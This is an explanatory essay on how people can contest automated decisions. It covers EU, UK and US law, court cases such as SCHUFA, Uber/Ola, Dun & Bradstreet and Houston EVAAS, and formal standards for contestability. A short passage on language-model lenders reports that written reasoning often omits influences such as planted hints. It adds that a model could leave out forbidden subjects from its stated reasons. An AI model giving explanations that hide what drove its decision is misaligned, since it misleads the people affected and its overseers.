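People who contest a decision often need help from someone who knows the procedure. Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026), in *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, developed an interface to help social counsellors understand and contest the outputs of a welfare-fraud detection system on behalf of their clients. Working with counsellors, they first studied what information the counsellors needed, then turned those needs into software requirements, and finally designed and evaluated a rough and a detailed version of the interface.

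The counsellors prioritised information about the procedure and tools for exploring the model's predictions. They wanted explanations to be short, easy to understand, and sensitive to how the information might affect a client emotionally. Tests of accuracy don't measure this emotional effect. For example, a chart showing a claimant which facts about their life made them look like a fraudster may be correct but cruel to send without comment.

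Schmude and colleagues found that explanations could help counsellors identify reasons to contest a decision and discuss it with clients. Conversational explanations let counsellors ask the questions that mattered in a particular case. Human intervention remained crucial because contesting a decision involved the counsellor, the client and the agency. Counsellors can also help with the problem of long files, since someone who sees many cases can learn which entries are worth checking.

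### What small studies can and cannot show

Interviews and design studies are good at finding needs that researchers had not thought of. If one person in ten has a certain need, a random sample of 21 people has an 89% chance of including at least one person who has it. A survey with fixed answers would miss that need if nobody had thought to list it.

Small samples are poor at showing how common a need is. If 10 people in a random sample of 21 asked for a telephone number, the true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 70%. Yurrita and colleagues did not interview a random sample. They recruited people through housing websites, posters and personal contacts. All the participants had a home to rent out, and most had a background in a field such as computing, engineering, law or business. Welfare claimants may need other things. In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala,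 Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) point to a gap between research on contesting algorithms and how people actually contest decisions, especially in marginalised communities.

The participants were also reacting to an imaginary accusation, so what they asked for may differ from what they would use if they faced a real penalty. The interviews did not test whether getting what they asked for would help them win. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people with a known error in their file to receive different kinds of letter, then counting how many find the error and get it corrected. Neither study did this, so they are more useful to a decision-maker for choosing what to try than for judging what works.

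Yurrita et al. (2025) used 21 interviews to identify three factors that affect how people judge decision-makers: the decision-maker's profile, the type of model, and the source of the data. They then measured these effects in a study with 223 people.

### Reasons written by a language model

A large language model, which learns from text to produce more text, can also act as a classifier. A lender could give the model a lending policy and an applicant's file, and get back "refuse" with a paragraph of reasons. These may read like a letter from a careful loan officer, and the applicant could ask follow-up questions. But the model produces its reasons the same way it produces any other text, and nothing guarantees that they led to the refusal.

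A tester can check the fidelity of such reasons by changing the applicant's file and running the model again. Suppose the paragraph mentions only debt. The tester could change the applicant's postcode and leave everything else the same. If the model now consistently approves the loan over many runs, the postcode influenced the refusal and the stated reasons left it out. Repeated runs are necessary because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

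Tests with people usually don't measure whether an explanation shows what the model relied on. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) planted errors in models' written reasoning and asked participants to find the faulty step. A person can do this perfectly without learning whether the model relied on that step. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 1,277 people judged whether texts came from a person or an AI, most of them with explanations from a language model. The experiment measured their accuracy, which an explanation could improve by pointing out a useful clue that the model had not used.

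Many language models write out reasoning steps before they answer, but these steps are often incomplete. When researchers add a hint at an answer to a question, the models often change their answer to match the hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

A model assessing a loan application could likewise refuse it because of something in the file that its written explanation never mentions. If the lender told the model to avoid certain subjects, the explanation might leave them out without any change in the decision.

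An explanation that doesn't accurately reflect how the model reached its decision can still help an applicant if it quotes their record. An applicant who owes 2,000 euros and reads "your debt of 6,000 euros is too high" can tell the file is wrong, even if something else drove the decision. To learn whether the error mattered, the lender would have to correct the debt and run the model again several times.

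## What the law requires decision-makers to explain

A lender that refuses an applicant has little incentive to show them the data or formula it used. Whether the law requires this depends on the country, and often on whether a person took part in the decision. In the European Union, most of the rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 to nearly every organisation that handles personal data there.

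### Two articles and a recital

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

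Under the right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them. The organisation must normally answer within a month, free of charge. Under Article 15(1)(h), someone who faces an automated decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to provide the same information without being asked when it obtains the data, usually before it makes any decision. If the data is wrong, Article 16 lets the person demand a correction.

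None of these articles mentions an explanation of a decision, but Recital 71 includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals do not create rights on their own.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of individual decisions. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it produced a particular result. Articles 13, 14 and 15 use the same phrase about "the logic involved". Under Articles 13 and 14, the organisation has to supply this information before any decision exists, so the phrase can only refer to the system in general, and it should mean the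 same in Article 15. They also cited the drafting history, in which the European Parliament proposed putting a right to explanation in the binding text but the final version left it in a non-binding recital. On this reading, a lender would have to tell a loan applicant that it scores income, debt and time in the job, but not that the applicant's debt had lowered the score by 18 points.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is "meaningful" only if the person can use it, and that people need it above all to exercise their other rights, including the right to contest. They also doubted that anyone could separate the two sorts of explanation. The loan score supports this doubt, because an applicant who knows the formula and the three recorded figures can calculate the 38. A full account of the system therefore already explains the decision.

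Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale thought that both sides expected too much of a right to an explanation. Most people have neither the time nor the expertise to use an explanation, and a right limited to fully automated decisions would miss many harmful ones. Edwards and Veale had more hope for duties that do not depend on individuals coming forward, such as impact assessments and certification. The interviews with Amsterdam home-owners and the work with social counsellors give this view some support, since people in both studies wanted help with the procedure as well as information.

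Wachter and colleagues had the stronger argument about the law's history, while Selbst and Powles had the stronger one about its purpose. The Court of Justice of the EU, whose interpretation binds national courts, later gave more weight to purpose.

### When a credit score is itself a decision

Many lenders buy scores from credit agencies instead of calculating their own. In the case behind the Court's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, a lender refused a person a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. The person asked SCHUFA to provide information and delete allegedly wrong entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

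If the Court had accepted that only the lender made a decision, nobody would have owed the applicant an explanation of the score. SCHUFA would not have counted as a decision-maker, and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court instead ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions, which protects people whether or not they invoke it.

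The judgment leaves room for argument about how much weight a lender must give a score to rely on it "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every instance. A lender that refuses everyone below a cut-off is therefore clearly covered, and its applicants can put their questions to the agency. It is less clear whether the judgment covers a lender that combines the score with an interview and sometimes approves people with low scores. This uncertainty does not affect the invented lender's applicants, because that lender calculates its own score and applies its own threshold.

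### Uber, Ola and the human who signs

A company can also try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm the software's recommendations. Amsterdam's Court of Appeal considered this tactic in April 2023, in three cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola with the support of a drivers' union. The drivers worked in the UK and Portugal, but the companies ran their European operations from the Netherlands.

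Uber had closed several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said a specialist team had reviewed each case, and in 2021 a lower court accepted that the decisions were therefore not fully automated. The Court of Appeal concluded that the employees' involvement was hardly more than symbolic, because Uber had not spoken to the drivers before acting and gave the judges little information about what its employees had examined or were qualified to assess. Article 22 therefore applied, and Uber had to explain the decisions.

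Ola had calculated a fraud probability for each driver and made automatic deductions from their pay. The court ordered the company to disclose the main criteria behind such decisions and the role each had played, so that drivers could check whether Ola had processed their data correctly and lawfully. Both companies argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help people cheat. The judges accepted that these interests counted but found it disproportionate to withhold everything from people who had lost income or work.

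Uber had also accused the drivers of abusing the right of access, because they and their union wanted the data for a wider dispute about working conditions. The Dutch courts rejected this argument, ruling that a person may have a second motive for an access request. This ruling matters again now that the EU is considering changes to the right of access.

In October 2023, an Amsterdam court found that Uber had still not adequately explained its decisions to two of the drivers who had won their case, and held it liable for €584,000 in penalties. Few individuals could have kept a case going that long without a union.

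Based on these cases, if a lender tells a refused loan applicant that an employee made the decision, the applicant should ask what that employee looked at and whether they had the authority to decide differently, because an employee who sees only "38, refuse" and clicks a button has not made a decision in any useful sense.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The most important judgment on explanations arose from a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, reports that an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer the contract because an automated assessment had found their credit standing insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which specialises in such assessments, had provided it. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR because it had not given the customer meaningful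 information about the logic involved or, at least, properly explained why it could not.

That decision was final, but it did not specify what the company had to hand over. The customer went to a second court to enforce the decision, and that court asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information" requires in practice.

On 27 February 2025, the Court ruled that the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it *actually applied*, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. In the full judgment, the Court called this a genuine right to an explanation. It derived the right largely from Article 22, because people who do not know the reasons for a decision cannot express a view on it or contest it effectively. The ruling is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued eight years earlier, and it excludes the narrower reading, under which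 people could learn only how the system works in general.

Dun & Bradstreet could not have complied by sending the customer its algorithm. The GDPR requires information to be concise and intelligible, and the Court held that an algorithm alone is neither. A detailed description of every step would fail for the same reason. The Court suggested that an organisation could instead tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is in substance a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not make it compulsory.

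An organisation that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which balances the interests and determines how much the person may see. National law cannot settle the question in advance, so the Court ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

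This procedure is a reasonable compromise, and it matches the suggestion that an independent auditor examine secret models in confidence. But the person affected has to persuade an authority to act, may wait a long time for the result, and cannot comment on material they have not seen. An authority without technical staff may also find it hard to tell a real secret from an ordinary scorecard.

The Court also did not say how many variations an organisation should describe or who chooses them, so a lender could still mention only the change that suits it.

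### What the lender would have to write

Suppose the applicant with a score of 38 asks the lender for the logic behind the refusal, and the lender's software made the decision alone. An answer that follows the judgment could look like this:

| What the applicant needs to know | What the lender could write |
|---|---|
| Which data it used | An income of €40,000, a debt of €6,000 and two years in the present job, with the source and date of each figure |
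| How it used them | Income and time in the job add points, and debt takes points away, more so for people with under three years in the job. The total was 38 and approval requires 50 |
| What would have changed the result | An income of €52,000, a debt of €2,000 or four years in the job, with the other two figures as they are |
| What the decision means | The loan is refused, and how long the lender will keep the score or use it for other applications |
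| How to contest it | The name or office of an employee who can change the decision, and how to send documents |

The last row comes from Article 22, not the right of access, but a letter without it would be of little use to an applicant who has found a mistake. The first row is the easiest to write and probably the most valuable, because it lets the applicant spot a wrong record.

Several common replies would not be enough. "Your score was too low" does not identify which data were used or how. The formula alone omits the applicant's figures and is hard for many people to understand. A leaflet on how credit scoring works does not describe what happened to this applicant, although it would have satisfied the interpretation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi proposed.

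The letter partly reveals the lender's formula, because the three alternatives show some of the weights. The lender might object to this and could ask the authority to let it leave out one or two alternatives, but it could not simply refuse to answer.

A lender that uses a neural network with 400 features must give the same sort of answer, but will find it harder to write. The answer has to describe the procedure "actually applied". A LIME chart describes a simple model that approximates the network near one case, and a SHAP chart depends on a reference that the lender chose. The lender could include either chart with its answer, but if it sent only the chart, it would have trouble showing that it had described the procedure it used. This is an inference from the Court's wording, as the Court did not discuss particular methods.

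### Article 86 of the AI Act

The right to contest a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to solely automated decisions, which leaves a large gap. If a loan officer refuses a loan after considering a classifier's output along with other evidence, the decision is not solely automated. The applicant can still ask for a copy of their data, but they cannot contest the refusal under Article 22, and their right to information about the classifier's logic is much less certain.

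The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up edition of the Act, reproduces Article 86 in its current form. A person has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" under these conditions:

1. A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system, made a decision on the basis of the system's output.
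2. The system is a high-risk one listed in Annex III of the Act, and is not a safety component of critical infrastructure.
3. The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.
4. The person considers that this harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer then has to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, whether or not a human took part. Annex III covers systems for recruitment, admission to schools and universities, detecting cheating in exams, and assessing people's creditworthiness, among others.

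In other ways, Article 86 is weaker than the GDPR, because it gives people no right to human review or to contest the decision. A person who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. The authority takes the complaint into account in its general supervision but has no duty to reopen the individual decision. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Since the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the GDPR has provided it for fully automated decisions, so Article 86 mainly benefits people whose cases a human really did consider.

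The Act covers only systems that *infer* how to produce their outputs. Its recitals exclude programs that just carry out rules written by people. Article 86 would not apply to the invented lender's loan formula if its managers wrote the loan formula themselves, however many people it affected, but it probably would if a learning algorithm had produced the weights from past loans.

### When Article 86 starts to matter

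The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act is almost certainly not available yet. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act to postpone many of its duties, though the amendment did not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions.

The Act has applied since 2 August 2026, subject to the exceptions listed in Article 113. Under one of these, Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the general date applies to it. But it gives rights only against users of a "high-risk AI system", and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk, Article 6(2), is in Section 1 of Chapter III. Until December 2027, therefore, no system can formally meet the central condition of Article 86.

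Users of credit classifiers in service in December 2026 have no duty under Article 86 yet, even if being "listed in Annex III", as Article 86 puts it, is enough to make a system high-risk whatever the status of Article 6. Article 111(2) covers high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the Chapter III rules begin to apply, which includes all of these classifiers. The Act binds the operators of such systems, defined to include deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date.

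The same rule will limit the right after December 2027. A lender that put its classifier into service in 2025 and leaves the design unchanged can keep using it without having to give explanations under Article 86, so its customers may have to wait for this right until it replaces the software. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same, so a claimant flagged by a welfare office's classifier may eventually get the right.

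A court could still interpret Article 86 more generously, since the amended text doesn't address it directly. For now, an applicant should rely on the GDPR.

### The plan to change the GDPR

The GDPR may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU digital laws. The part on AI became the July 2026 amendment, but the part on data protection, which would affect the rules on automated decisions and the right of access, is still under negotiation.

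The Commission wanted Article 22 to set out when an organisation may make automated decisions, instead of beginning with a right not to be subject to them. It also wanted to clarify when automation is "necessary" for a contract. Data protection authorities have interpreted this word strictly, so an organisation cannot rely on it if an effective and less intrusive method is available. Under the proposal, automation could be necessary even if a human could have made the same decision. A loan applicant could then no longer object that a loan officer could have reviewed the file. The rights to human intervention and to contest the decision would remain.

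Critics expect the proposal to have large effects. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that it would make automated decisions easier, where current law generally bans them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in credit and employment, with human intervention only a formality. EDRi's warning deserves more weight. The ban already has an exception for contracts with customers, and online lenders already refuse people automatically, so whether a human will seriously review a refusal afterwards matters more to the applicant than the general ban.

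The change to access requests could do more damage to people who contest decisions. According to AK Europa, the Commission's proposal would limit the right of access to data protection purposes. EDRi adds that organisations could refuse, delay or charge for requests they regarded as abusive or excessive. Someone who wants to know why a lender refused them, and who might sue, has a purpose besides data protection. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in favour of a patient who had such a purpose and wanted a free copy of dental records to pursue a claim against the dentist. Uber could have objected to the drivers' requests on the same ground. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that similarly concluded that the proposal weakens employees' data protection rights.

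### What the member states want, and where Parliament stands

The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, has softened parts of the proposal. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the new structure of Article 22 from an early compromise text. The Council of the EU's draft negotiating mandate (2026) followed on 22 June. Its recitals restore the right not to be subject to automated decisions but keep the Commission's point that, for contracts, an organisation is not barred from automating a decision just because a human could also make it. If several automated methods would work equally well, the organisation should use the least intrusive one.

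The June draft shifts the focus for access requests from whether the person's purpose is data protection to whether they have an "abusive intention", which the organisation has to demonstrate. Its examples include offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit, and provoking an infringement to claim compensation. An ordinary applicant looking for a mistake in their file would be safe. A more troubling example is requests intended to adversely affect court proceedings. A lender facing a lawsuit could try to present a request for evidence as one of these, although it would have to prove the intention.

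The Council of the EU announced its agreed position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the text, and that Germany had wanted the Commission to assess the likely effects beforehand. Public discussion of the agreement has been mostly about cookies and AI training, and much less about automated decisions.

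The European Parliament has to adopt its own position before the two can negotiate a final law. Rudl expected this in February 2027. The privacy organisation noyb counted more than a thousand proposed amendments to the data protection and cookie rules in its *Ranking*. *Digital Omnibus*, an article by Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament has since paused its negotiations because of divisions within its largest group, the European People's Party, so February looks optimistic. Until the changes take effect, the current Articles 15 and 22 apply as the Court has interpreted them.

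### The British version

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law that June. Its rules on automated decisions, which came into force in February 2026, replace Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D.

Organisations in the UK may now make most fully automated decisions on any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, whereas they previously needed a contract, a law or consent. Stricter rules apply if the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records. For every significant automated decision, the organisation must give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Under the statute, a decision is automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement", which is roughly the test the Amsterdam judges had applied to Uber's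 reviewers.

A refused loan applicant usually wants a review and a reason, and British law provides for both, so the practical difference from the EU is smaller than it looks. The quality of the reason is less certain. British courts may take the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments into account but are not bound by them, because the Court of Justice delivered both after the UK had left the EU. The government can also specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement, so the protection could become narrower without a new Act.

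### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, require a lender to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. These requirements apply whether a person, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that the complexity of a lender's model does not excuse the lender from meeting them.

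Regulation B expressly bars a lender from explaining a decision merely by saying that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or failed to reach the qualifying score. The reasons must relate to the factors the lender actually scored. The official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

For lenders that use a scoring system, the commentary accepts more than one way of picking the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The factors on which the applicant fell furthest behind become the reasons. With invented averages, the loan example comes out like this:

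| | Income | Years in job | Debt | Total, with 10 starting points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 40 | 6 | −18 | 38 |
| Average of those who only just passed | 46 | 9 | −15 | 50 |
| Average of all applicants | 42 | 18 | −8 | 62 |

Compared with people who only just passed, the applicant's largest shortfalls are 6 points for income and 3 each for time in the job and debt. Compared with everybody, the largest are 12 points for time in the job and 10 for debt, with only 2 for income. Both lists of reasons are lawful, because the regulation lets the lender choose the reference group. Shapley values also depend on the choice of reference.

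The notice can also be very short. A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is a sufficient reason. Nor does it have to state the figure it recorded or the figure that would have been enough. An applicant whose debt the lender had wrongly recorded might read "excessive obligations in relation to income", assume that the lender was strict about a small debt, and not question the decision.

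The Fair Credit Reporting Act partly makes up for this if the lender used a report from a credit bureau. The lender must name the bureau, and the applicant has 60 days to request a free copy of the report from it. If the applicant disputes an entry, the bureau generally has to investigate within 30 days and correct or delete what it cannot verify. Applicants can find and fix errors this way, but no general American rule obliges the lender to reconsider the refusal.

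| | European Union | United Kingdom | United States (credit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the duty cover decisions with real human involvement? | Mostly not, until Article 86 of the AI Act takes effect | Mostly not | Yes |
| Does the applicant have to ask? | Usually, for an explanation of the individual decision | The organisation has to provide information about the decision | No, though the lender may wait for a request before listing the reasons |
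| What does the applicant receive? | The data used and how the decision-maker used them | Information about the decision, in detail still to be settled | The principal reasons |
| Can the applicant demand a human review? | Yes, if the lender relied on a contract or consent | Yes | No |

The American duty covers more refusals and requires less effort from applicants, but the European one provides much more to those who use it. A legislature has no obvious need to choose between them, and a lender could send every refused applicant the fuller letter without waiting for a request.

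### The Houston teachers

Outside credit, Americans who want to challenge a classifier's decision often have no statute to rely on. If the decision-maker is a public body, they can turn to the Constitution, which forbids states from depriving people of life, liberty or property without due process of law. Teachers in Houston, Texas, did this successfully.

The Houston school district rated its teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical system run by the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the test results of a teacher's pupils with the results expected from their earlier scores, and attributed the difference to the teacher. The district used the ratings to decide whose contracts to end. SAS treated the formulas and source code as trade secrets. Teachers received their scores and some general information, but neither they nor the district could recalculate the scores. The teachers' union and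 several of its members sued.

In May 2017, a federal judge allowed the teachers' central claim to go to trial. A score could be wrong for many reasons, from a typing mistake to a fault in the code, and the teachers had no meaningful way to check. Their expert had testified, without contradiction, that nobody could verify the scores without access to the secret material. The district argued that due process did not entitle teachers to that much information, but the judge thought a jury could find that the teachers had received too little to protect their jobs from mistakes.

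The evidence also showed that each teacher's score depended on other teachers' scores, so the district could not correct one record alone. It would have had to rerun the analysis for all its schools, at considerable expense, and this might have changed the ratings of teachers who had never complained. The district had told teachers that it would not do this. In the loan example, correcting a debt changes only that applicant's score. A decision-maker that chooses a system like Houston's therefore makes errors harder to correct from the outset.

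The teachers lost their other main argument, that the system was too inaccurate and arbitrary to use. American courts require only that such a policy be rationally connected to a legitimate aim, and a rough measure of teaching can meet that test. The judge therefore would not reject a system just for being flawed, but could object to one whose results nobody was able to check.

The Court of Justice requires a company to show its trade secrets to a court or an authority, which decides how much to pass on. The Houston judge was instead prepared to leave SAS's secrets alone and consider whether the district could keep using them to make such decisions. This puts the pressure on the public body, which chose the supplier and can choose another. It is a good model for public contracts, because an agency that will have to justify its decisions should not buy a system it cannot explain.

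The case was settled before trial in October 2017. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on these scores while the teachers had no way to verify them, and it paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. A private lender's customers could not have brought the same claim, because the constitutional duty of due process binds only public bodies.

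## What evidence can overturn a decision

The GDPR lets people contest certain automated decisions, but it does not specify what evidence should overturn them. Many researchers expect explanations to supply that evidence. A refused applicant would read the explanation, notice something wrong and use it to challenge the decision.

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, point out that people rely on intuition to notice when something is wrong. An explanation only describes what a model does. To judge whether the model should do it, people compare the description with what they already know, as doctors did when they saw a model treat asthma as a sign of lower risk. In another example, LIME showed that a network relied on snow in the background of photographs to tell wolves from huskies. People see the mistake at once because they recognise snow, know that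 it is not part of a wolf, and can guess that wolves often live in snowy places.

Such a guess can be convincing without being true. While writing the article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had appeared in the snow until they looked it up, and the story would have been just as plausible with the animals swapped.

Intuition is less useful when a pattern is merely strange. If the hospital's model had linked the risk to skin cancer instead of asthma, even a specialist might not have been able to tell whether the link made sense. Machine learning is valuable partly because it finds patterns nobody would have thought of, so people may be able to read a model but not judge it. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built a model, including the options they rejected. An applicant who doubts that debt should count for less after three years in a job would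 learn more from the lender's reasons for that rule than from the formula.

### Three standards for one decision

Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should make a decision-maker, by its own standards, reverse a decision. They compare the actual decision with two others. In the loan example, suppose again that an applicant with 50 points has an 80% chance of repaying and one with 38 points has a 67% chance.

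| Decision | What it depends on | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | y, the fact the lender wants to know | Approve if this applicant would repay |
| Epistemically correct | Whether p(x), the true probability given the true features, passes the threshold τ | Approve if at least 80% of people with the same true income, debt and time in the job repay |
| Actual | Whether p̂(x̃), the model's estimate from the recorded features, passes τ | Refuse, because the estimate is 67% |

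A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the normatively correct decision, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the epistemically correct one. A decision may be contestable in one way but not the other. For example, an applicant who has a true 75% chance of repaying, and who would in fact repay, can say that the lender misjudged them but not that it departed from its policy.

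"Normative" here refers only to the lender's own aims, whatever their moral worth. Appealing to those aims is useful in practice because most disputes end in negotiation rather than in court, and a lender cannot easily dismiss an argument based on its own policy.

Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker levels. A decision is "somewhere contestable" if the model makes an epistemically incorrect decision about some case with similar features. The model is "somewhere inaccurate" if its estimate is wrong for some similar case, even if the decision is right. Most models have errors somewhere, so neither finding is enough to reverse a particular refusal.

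### Why explanations point only to errors nearby

Counterfactual explanations, LIME and Anchors can each conflict with a common intuition. The table shows what such a conflict proves if the intuition is correct.

| Intuition | Explanation that conflicts with it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Very similar people should get the same decision | A counterfactual in which a tiny change reverses the decision | The model decides wrongly about some similar case |
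| More income should never lower the chance of approval | A negative LIME coefficient for income | The model's estimate is wrong for some similar case |
| Certain facts are reason enough to approve | An anchor for refusal that overlaps with those facts | The model decides wrongly about some similar case |

Two loan applicants each have an income of 43 and a debt of 6, but one has been in the job for 35 months and the other for 36. If the lender counts completed years, the first scores 10 + 43 + 6 − 18 = 41 and the second scores 10 + 43 + 9 − 12 = 50. Anyone who thinks that a month should not matter will conclude that the lender has misjudged one of them, but the mistake may be approving the second applicant rather than rejecting the first.

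Freiesleben and colleagues use a simple example to show that a person can find a real error in a model and still have no claim to a loan. Their model has one feature, x, between 0 and 1. The true probability of repayment equals x and the threshold for approval is one half, but the faulty model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses a person at 0.2 and would have approved the same person at 0.26. Both cases deserve the same decision, as intuition suggests, but that decision is a refusal because both values are below one half. The error is the approval at 0.26.

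LIME explanations prove even less. The same model's estimate falls as x rises above one half, although the true probability keeps rising. A person with x = 0.6 would see a negative coefficient and could correctly infer that the model is inaccurate, since it estimates a probability of 0.8 when the true probability is 0.6. Yet the model approves everyone within 0.1 of this person, and all of those approvals are correct. The inference is also valid only if LIME's line fits the model well enough that its average squared error is smaller than the variance the feature's own term contributes to the line.

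Real data can produce the same conflicts. On a set of 1,000 German credit records, a deep decision tree rejected an applicant's request for 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for a larger amount, 1,382. Hardly anyone would defend that rule. The tree classified about 68% of the test cases correctly, while approving everybody would have been correct about 70% of the time, since 700 of the 1,000 borrowers were good risks. The counterfactual is a good reason to stop using the tree, but it does not show that this applicant would repay.

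Intuitions can also be wrong. A lender may rightly approve an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old who cannot legally sign the contract. Very high incomes sometimes come from irregular self-employment, which can make repayment less likely.

These results concern proof that a decision is wrong. A conflict between an explanation and a sound intuition is not proof, but it can make it more likely that the decision is wrong, which may be enough to ask for a review.

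### A wrong record

An incorrect record can be enough to overturn a decision. Suppose the applicant who scored 38 can prove a true debt of 1,000 euros instead of 6,000. The score is then:

10 + 40 + (3 × 2) − (3 × 1) = 53

The lender should approve the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a refusal in such a case is epistemically contestable if the model decides correctly on the data it receives. This assumption is strong, but the applicant can use it without believing in the model, and the lender would have to cast doubt on its own model to reject it.

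Errors can enter a file in ways the applicant might not guess. A credit history may contain the same entry twice, or the lender may have collected court records about someone else with the same name. The applicant therefore needs to see the file and to know whether a correction would change the outcome. For example, correcting a debt to its true value of 3,000 euros would give a score of only 47.

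To settle this, Freiesleben and colleagues propose "what-if" access, which lets the applicant submit a limited number of inputs and see the model's output for each. Applicants could then avoid gathering documents for a correction that wouldn't change the decision. Someone whose income varies from month to month, and who therefore has no single correct figure to give, could test the lowest and highest plausible figures to see whether the decision changes.

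### Equally good models that disagree

A lender's developers make many choices when they train a model. Some reflect knowledge of lending, some are conventions, and some are arbitrary, such as the random seed. Other choices would have produced other models with about the same accuracy. The Rashomon set is usually defined as the set of models that perform well. Freiesleben and colleagues also require the models to come from the same selection process, so that each is consistent with what the developers know about lending. Predictive multiplicity occurs when these models disagree about one person.

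Suppose the lender trains ten such models and four would approve the applicant. The estimated lower bound on the chance of an epistemically incorrect decision is the smaller of the two shares:

min(4/10, 6/10) = 0.4

Only one decision is epistemically correct, so either the six models that refuse this applicant are wrong or the four that approve are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 0.4 chance of being wrong about this applicant.

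The theorem assumes that the lender's own model is a random draw from the selection process and that the recorded features contain no errors. A lender with good reason to think its model is better than the others could deny that it is a random draw. The estimate also requires the comparison models to be independent draws from the same process. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to build the set of comparison models without reference to the applicant's features, which would stop a lender from choosing only models that support the refusal.

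Ten models give a rough estimate. If 40% of all possible models would approve, a sample of ten would contain between two and six approving models about 90% of the time. The estimate is also too low on average. If exactly half of all possible models would approve, the true bound is 0.5, but estimates from samples of ten would average about 0.38.

The bound describes the random choice of a model, before anyone knows what that model decided, so it doesn't mean there is a 40% chance that this refusal was wrong. If refusal is the correct decision, the four approving models are wrong and the applicant has no epistemic complaint. An approved applicant could have the same split among the models and the same bound of 0.4. The split does show that the outcome may have depended on something as arbitrary as a random seed, which is a strong argument for a review but a weaker one for approval. A lender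 could also respond by having all ten models vote, and the applicant would lose six to four.

If the models' estimates of an applicant's chance of repaying all lie between 78% and 82%, the applicant is a borderline case. If a lost customer costs 1 and an unpaid loan costs 4, approving someone with a 79% chance of repaying has an expected cost of 0.84, compared with 0.79 for refusing, so the lender would lose very little by approving. If the estimates run from 40% to 95%, they put the applicant in very different risk groups, and the lender should look for more information.

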